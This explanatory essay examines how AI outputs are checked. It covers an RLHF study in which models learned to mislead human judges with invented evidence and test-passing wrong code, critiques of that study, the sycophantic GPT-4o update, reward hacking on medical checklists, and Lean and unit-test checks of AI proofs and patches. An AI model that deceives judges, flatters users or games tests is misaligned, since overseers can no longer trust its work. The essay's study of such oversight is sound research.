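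Developers want correctness ($R^*$), can measure human approval ($R^{\text{human}}$) at some expense, and train on a proxy ($R^{\text{train}}$) because it is cheaper. A generator can exploit errors that only the proxy makes. For example, an earlier summarising system trained on an automatic score produced text that was barely readable. People notice that kind of failure at once, but they are much less likely to notice when the generator exploits a weakness that the proxy learned from them. If raters trust any answer that contains statistics, the reward model will score such answers highly, and the generator will learn to supply statistics, real or invented. The proxy score and human approval then both rise while correctness stays the same, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

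### What happened to the judges

In the reading task, the generator chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues started from Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, and trained two versions. One learned from the scores of a task-specific reward model, which imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments. The other learned from the scores of a general reward model, based on users' choices in Chatbot Arena, a public comparison of chatbots.

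For programming, the team had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the team used the two easiest tests as a stand-in for human judgement. The results of these tests correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as well as different people's verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

The reading judges were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs and could run them on their own tests. None of the judges knew which outputs came from the trained versions. The team had hired 45 readers and 20 programmers but dropped ten from each group after a trial, for reasons such as low accuracy, carelessness and cheating.

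These judges were experts only in a loose sense, and they had only three minutes. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, and most people can read about a fifth of that in the time.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
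| Wrongful approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Judges who made more errors after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness barely improved. For the general reward, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on instability in training, gives the change as −1.8 points, well within the margin of error for 250 questions. The wrongful approval rates rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points. Each rise has a margin of error of roughly ±13 points, because the rates are based on questions that the generator got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each column.

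The judges had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. A more lenient judge approves more wrong answers but also more right ones. About half of the answers in the reading task were right, and under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, leniency alone would have raised the error rate by only one or two points. It rose by 7 points with the general reward and by 16 with the task-specific one, where the judges did worse than chance.

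The evaluators didn't try less hard when judging the trained model's work. The reading judges used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. Correctness then rose and wrongful approvals increased far less, which suggests that the proxies, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

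### How the wrong answers persuaded

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence for wrong answers. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the arguments were often inconsistent. In one, the model began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the model stuck to one answer, cited plausible figures or selected quotations, and made subtler reasoning errors. The judges had been using inconsistency as a sign of a wrong answer, and training largely removed that inconsistency.

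The programming judges had looked for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and such code was less common after training. The wrong programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, so the judges relied more on running their own tests. One wrong program from the trained model passed all the tests its judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the judge's first test. The training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests, the kind the judges also wrote.

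Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used one to detect flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, with near-perfect results. On Wen and colleagues' model, the probe did little better than guessing.

### The flaws in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) wanted to build on this experiment but found problems when they reran its code. They describe the problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on ICLR's blog track.

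The most serious problem was that neither reward model had the passage when it scored arguments during training. Each had only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so its score could reflect whether the argument sounded plausible but not whether it was true. The task-specific model had also learned to score arguments without the passages.

The generator saw only the beginning of each passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. If the generator answered the other 12% or so perfectly and guessed the rest, its accuracy would be about 56%, compared with about 52% at the start. It could therefore become much more persuasive but almost no more accurate. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, real quality $G$ was nearly fixed, so approval $M$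 could grow only through the error $\varepsilon$. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original training, the generator ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of its answers.

In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code, which judges find hard to read.

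Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions none of this, which is slightly too strong. A table in the paper's appendix lists the reward models' inputs, and the passage isn't among them, but the paper does not discuss the omission.

### What the corrected run showed

Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward. They gave both models the full passages, which meant switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, a newer model that accepts longer texts. They also had the generator reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

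They attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text, but another of their runs complicates this. When they kept the new model and instructions but withheld the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but the pattern they were looking for, a rising proxy with falling correctness, did not return. The new model or the new instructions must therefore have made some difference. Their definition of failure is also strict, since it excludes a run in which the proxy rises while accuracy stays flat, which is close to what Wen and colleagues had found.

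The corrected set-up restored the missing text, but it also changed the instructions, which now describe a system that marks whether each quotation appears in the passage. This technical verification makes invented quotations much less useful to the generator, and many real reward models lack it.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model's wrong answers are. If judges still approved 70% of them, as they did for the original trained model, about 20% of all the corrected model's answers would be both wrong and approved. That share was about 35% for the original trained model and 22% before training.

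In their reanalysis, Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. But they doubt the experiment shows how strong the effect is in standard training on hired raters' judgements, and they think its flaws probably inflated the results a good deal.

### The reply, and what survives

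Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the reanalysis, posted in December 2025. They said they had designed flaws into the rewards to imitate poor supervision. They still call the deception unintended because they had not told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. They hid the passage from the reward model because real judges can't check a long text in a few minutes. They also said that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may have to do it.

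This argument is partly persuasive, since a judge with three minutes for a 3,700-word passage is not much better placed than a reward model with no passage. But it doesn't explain why the generator should lack the passage too. It also fits poorly with the original paper, which contrasts its method with studies that use rewards "designed to be hacked" and attributes its effect to standard practices.

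The measurements of the judges remain valid, because how the model was trained does not change what people did with its answers. People with relevant experience approved many more wrong answers after the generator had adapted to a reward that could not detect errors. However, the reading task does not support the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. At most, the experiment shows what can happen when neither the generator nor the reward has access to the facts.

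The programming result is more credible because the missing passages did not affect it. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws they found explained most of it. But nobody has run a corrected version, and the model trained on two easy tests rather than on people's ratings, so the result is evidence about weak tests more than about approval.

The results of a separate experiment are consistent with those of the original paper. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a test called Marketplace, it also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and statements that are literally true but give a false impression.

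### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

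OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in standard tests and in a small user trial, but some expert testers, experienced staff who talk to each new model before release, said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

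Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for the *New York Times*, report that OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions. After tests of intelligence and safety, the company tried a handful of them on users. Users preferred the version known as HH and were more likely to come back to it every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH was too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going.

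The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the newspaper that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

The trial could not have served as an independent check, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, chosen among the candidates partly on the same basis, and then taken users' approval as evidence that the model was good. The expert testers used a different standard, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, and they noticed a problem that the company had no test for. This supports expert judgement, at least when the experts' verdicts are not part of the reward. If OpenAI trained future models on its testers' impressions, those impressions would gradually become less useful as a warning.

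We can't infer from one correct warning how often the testers catch real problems or raise needless alarms. They may also have felt that something was off about updates that turned out well. Some sycophantic versions weren't stopped. OpenAI went back to its March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. The company has since said that it will block releases over qualitative concerns even when user trials look good, and will test for sycophancy before each release.

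### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Wen and colleagues' experiment with current models and fully qualified experts. Two studies from 2026 examine the same problem in medicine, but AI models did all the grading. Both studies trained small open models using checklists, a common method when there is no simple test of whether an answer is correct. An AI grader marks which points on the checklist an answer covers, and the total becomes the reward.

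Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak grader with a stronger one. They used three leading models to check the checklist points that the generator had just learned to earn from each grader. The share of these points that all three models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

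However, a better grader did not make up for a poor checklist. AI judges preferred the trained model when they used the checklist and the original model when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even larger gap. Training on medical checklists raised a 4-billion-parameter model's checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, written by doctors and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and still failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

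This happened because adding a named item to an answer without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Shortening the answers hardly helped, but the researchers then grouped related points so that an answer earned credit only if it met every point in a group, and could lose that credit for serious faults such as delaying urgent care. The score on the doctors' criteria recovered to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's.

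That study used doctors' judgement only through the criteria they had written in advance. To measure how well experts can recognise wrong answers from a model trained on expert ratings, researchers would have to train a current model on such ratings, give the generator and the reward model everything the task requires, and have other experts judge the model's wrong answers from before and after training. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of wrong answers that experts approve would take about 360 verdicts on each version of the model. At an hour per verdict, a little less than GDPval's graders needed, that would be about 720 hours of expert time, nearly five times the 150 hours that Wen and colleagues' human study took.

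## Proofs and programs: expert review beside machine checking

Wen and colleagues could count the wrong programs their judges had approved because a full set of tests showed which programs failed. Technical verification is strongest for programs and mathematical proofs, though it still leaves some work to experts. In 2026, AI systems settled three well-known mathematical questions, and people confirmed each answer in a different way.

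### The unit distance conjecture: other mathematicians

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In the best arrangement he knew, a square grid, the number grows only slightly faster than $n$. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ the number stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing ever larger sets of points with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ such pairs for one fixed $\varepsilon$.

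In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues give a simplified proof in which $\varepsilon$ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Nobody could confirm an advantage this small by drawing points and counting, so a checker has to follow the argument, which uses advanced algebraic number theory.

OpenAI announced that a group of external mathematicians had checked the proof. Nine of them signed the *Remarks*, but that doesn't mean there were nine independent checks. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, both of OpenAI, verified the proof first. They asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory and was soon convinced. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, writes that he lacks the background to assess the proof in detail.

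The group's strongest evidence that the argument is correct is that they rebuilt it. The model had used many prime numbers and a delicate balance between two quantities. Will Sawin saw that a single prime was enough, which made the balance unnecessary. The group would probably have found an error in the central idea during that work.

### The Jacobian conjecture: arithmetic

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn one point into another using polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be reversed close to any point, and the conjecture is that it can then be reversed everywhere.

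In July Anthropic's model Fable helped find a counterexample in three dimensions. Terence Tao prints it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new:

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

Tao calls the verification extremely quick. The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, which algebra software can confirm by expanding it. The map also sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can tell from the result which point it started from. One of the three is (1, −3/2, 13/2). There $1+xy$ is −1/2, and the first coordinate of the result is

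$$\left(-\tfrac{1}{8}\right)\tfrac{13}{2} + \tfrac{9}{4}\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = -\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac{1}{4}$$

The other two coordinates are zero. Readers can check (0, 0, −1/4) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) the same way, without trusting Anthropic or Tao.

In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs. Their entry is dated 20 July, the day of the announcement, and other people published checks in Lean, a similar program, the same day.

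Understanding why the determinant is constant took longer. For it to be constant, 1,329 coefficients that could be non-zero must all be zero, and Tao wrote the post to explain why they are. He still has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one step.

### The Fourier transform: a proof checker

The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies. The standard method since 1965, the fast Fourier transform, needs on the order of $N \log N$ operations for $N$ samples. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that, in the usual theoretical model, the minimum is about $N\sqrt{\log N}$. The paper is 41 pages long, and nobody can check it with a little arithmetic. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that it came with a proof in Lean and that no specialist had published a review of the mathematics by 1 December. The evidence for the theorem therefore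 comes mostly from machine checking.

A proof in Lean works like this:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, in which every term has an exact definition.
2. A person or an AI system searches for a proof, often with the help of tactics, programs that fill in routine steps.
3. Lean turns the result into a complete record of every inference.
4. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, tests each inference against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any inference breaks one.

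People only need to trust the kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that a tactic can be arbitrarily complex without adding to what they must trust, because it still has to produce a proof for the kernel to check. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes the same division, in which tactics generate proofs and the kernel accepts or rejects them. The kernel checks only the inferences, so persuasive prose, such as the invented evidence that won over Wen and colleagues' reading judges, would have no effect.

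A Lean proof can still look more complete than it is. An author can fill a gap with the keyword `sorry` or add an axiom that assumes the hard part. Lean's manual recommends stronger checks for less trusted authors, and it treats AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious when choosing checks. The table is based on *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference.

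| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Catches gaps in the proof of the theorem itself, and honest bugs in tactics |
| Listing the axioms | Catches gaps in earlier results that the proof uses, and any added axioms |
| lean4checker | Tests the stored proof again, which catches some theorems that bypassed the kernel |
| Comparator | Compares the theorem with a statement that someone wrote beforehand, and can run several independently written kernels |

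Maier describes how a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt the Fourier proof on a personal computer in about four hours. Ikesan found no gaps and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Ikesan also changed the exponent in the statement to 1/3, and the checker correctly rejected the altered version. Dong and colleagues tested their teaching experts in the same way, by planting errors.

### Does the formal statement match the intended one?

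Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but it can't tell whether the statement is the one its author had in mind. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and writes this:

```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime → p + q = n :=
  ⟨0, 0, fun hp => absurd hp.1 Nat.not_prime_zero⟩
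```

The arrow means "if … then", where the author needed "and", so the theorem only requires two numbers that add up to $n$ *if* they are both prime. Zero isn't prime, so choosing zero twice satisfies the condition and gives a valid one-line proof.

A reader who knows Lean can catch this mistake by reading three lines, which is much less work than checking a long proof. Maier compared OpenAI's short formal statement of the Fourier theorem with the paper and found that they matched, although a corollary about multiplying polynomials was not included.

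The formal statement matches the paper less completely for another OpenAI result from the same day, which gives the lowest possible exponent for multiplying matrices as 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that the paper's theorem covers algorithms that use division, while the formal version excludes them. The gap is small because the mathematician Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that, over infinite fields, divisions can be removed without changing the exponent, but it takes someone who knows the subject to recognize this.

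On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. To confirm this, someone has to read about 156 formal statements and compare them with the originals.

Without a formal proof, readers must check the argument. By the same date OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. According to Maier, the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October had no Lean proofs and were withdrawn because of a sign error. A proof checker's kernel would catch that kind of mistake, which a tired referee might miss.

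### What only mathematicians can say

Lean checks whether a proof is correct but doesn't measure how important the theorem is. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, asks whether an AI proof has taught mathematicians something new about the problem. In the *Remarks*, he gives a qualified yes for the unit distance result, because it shows that number theory has more to offer discrete geometry than people suspected but introduces no powerful new geometric tools.

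The Fourier theorem also matters more for theory than for practice. As Maier points out, the possible gain is small at realistic sizes, at most a factor of $\sqrt{\log N}$, or roughly 4.5 for a signal of a million samples. The theoretical model ignores the time spent moving data, which accounts for most of the running time of real programs.

Even the company that publishes a proof can easily miss its importance. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the matrix paper also answered a second open question, about how large a circuit must be to tell whether all the items in a list are different. Two outside mathematicians noticed this after OpenAI had published the paper.

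Experts were much less reliable at guessing which statements were true. Most had believed Erdős's conjecture, and Gowers never thought of trying to disprove it. David Harvey, a specialist in fast multiplication, was similarly surprised in October, when OpenAI published a method faster than the bound most people in the field had considered optimal. After studying the ideas but before checking most of the details, he called the result plausible in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026). A referee who judged only by what seemed likely might have rejected both results without reading them.

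### Unit tests and a wrong program that passes

Most programs have no proof of correctness. Programmers rely instead on unit tests, each of which runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Here is a function that should recognise leap years, followed by three tests:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap_year(2024) == True
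assert is_leap_year(2023) == False
assert is_leap_year(2000) == True
```

All three tests pass, but the function is wrong. It treats 1900 as a leap year, although a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. Replacing the second line with `return year in (2000, 2024)` would pass the same tests without any rule for leap years. The test results are therefore the same for an honest mistake as for code that satisfies the tests without doing the task.

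More tests would expose both versions, but nobody can test every input of a realistic program. A formal proof could cover every input, but somebody would still have to state exactly what the program should do, and could get that wrong as easily as the Goldbach statement.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject an equally good alternative.

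### Would the maintainers accept the code?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared such tests with the judgement of experienced programmers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. According to Epoch AI, a model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the repair, and writes a patch. One set of tests checks whether the patch fixes the problem, and another checks whether everything that worked before still works.

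For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project adopts) from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of these patches had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had adopted years before. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch.

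The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR's averages imply that they accepted about 38% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. METR treats the human rate as the best achievable score. On that scale, the maintainers would still reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

The "roughly half" estimate is imprecise because it depends on the acceptance rate of only 47 human patches. The true rate for such patches could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Over that range, the adjusted share of rejected AI patches runs from about 30% to just over 50%.

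Maintainers rejected patches mainly because they did not fix the problem, broke other code, or were of poor quality, for instance because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder stresses that many rejections were for functional errors, not style. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models.

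The gap is better evidence about the tests than about the models' abilities. Each model had one attempt, whereas the human patches had usually been through rounds of comments before the projects adopted them. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and newer models have replaced all five. METR found weak evidence that the gap was widening, but that evidence largely disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available at release.

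METR had made a similar comparison in 2025 with only 18 tasks and one model. Its own staff reviewed the code knowing that an AI had written it. The tasks were also much larger, with human solutions averaging over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. METR therefore does not treat the two sets of results as strictly comparable.

### When tests and reviewers disagree

One reason to trust the tests is that the maintainers approved only 68% of the patches that their own projects had once accepted, so some of their rejections of AI patches must also reflect personal taste or mood. A test gives the same result every time, and no argument can change it. The maintainers also couldn't run tests during the study, so when they wrote that a patch did not work, they were relying on reading alone and may sometimes have been wrong.

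Their disagreement over the human patches was mostly about finishing touches, though. On average they thought those patches were 90% of the way to being acceptable. They could also see problems that no test had covered, such as a patch that removes an error message but leaves its cause in place, and tests don't measure whether the next programmer will understand the code.

But reviewers have limited attention. They can read 17 changed lines carefully, but 500 take much longer, and an AI system can produce them faster than anyone can review them. People who know a subject also overlook plain errors, as Dong and colleagues' 12 teachers did with the video on cell division.

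So it makes sense to run the tests first and have reviewers check only what passes. Reviewers can then turn the mistakes they find into new tests. A programmer who notices the mistake about 1900 can add that year to the list, so the tests will catch it from then on.

### Generators that adapt to the check

Generators can adapt to automated checks too, as Wen and colleagues' programming model did to its two easy tests. Companies now use AI to translate written proofs into formal Lean proofs, and often count a translation as a success if Lean accepts it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that an AI system can meet this standard by changing the meaning of what it translates. Its examples include OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The Lean version of that proof does not correspond to the written one.

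A valid formal proof of the right statement still establishes that the statement is true, whatever method it uses. But it doesn't show that the written argument is correct, and mathematicians will read and build on the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result applies to translating every possible text, so it doesn't stop an expert from checking one short statement.

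The examples don't show that training caused the mistranslations, which could be ordinary errors. But if a developer rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its output, a mistranslation that is easier to prove will earn the same reward as a faithful translation, and training will favour whichever the model produces more easily.

Comparator closes part of this gap, because the generator can't alter a statement that someone else fixed in advance. The protection depends on who wrote that statement. The Lean Language Reference says to write it in a trusted environment. For the Fourier theorem, however, OpenAI supplied both the statement and the proof, so it was useful to have an outsider read the statement. The equivalent for code is a set of tests that the generator has never seen and cannot edit.
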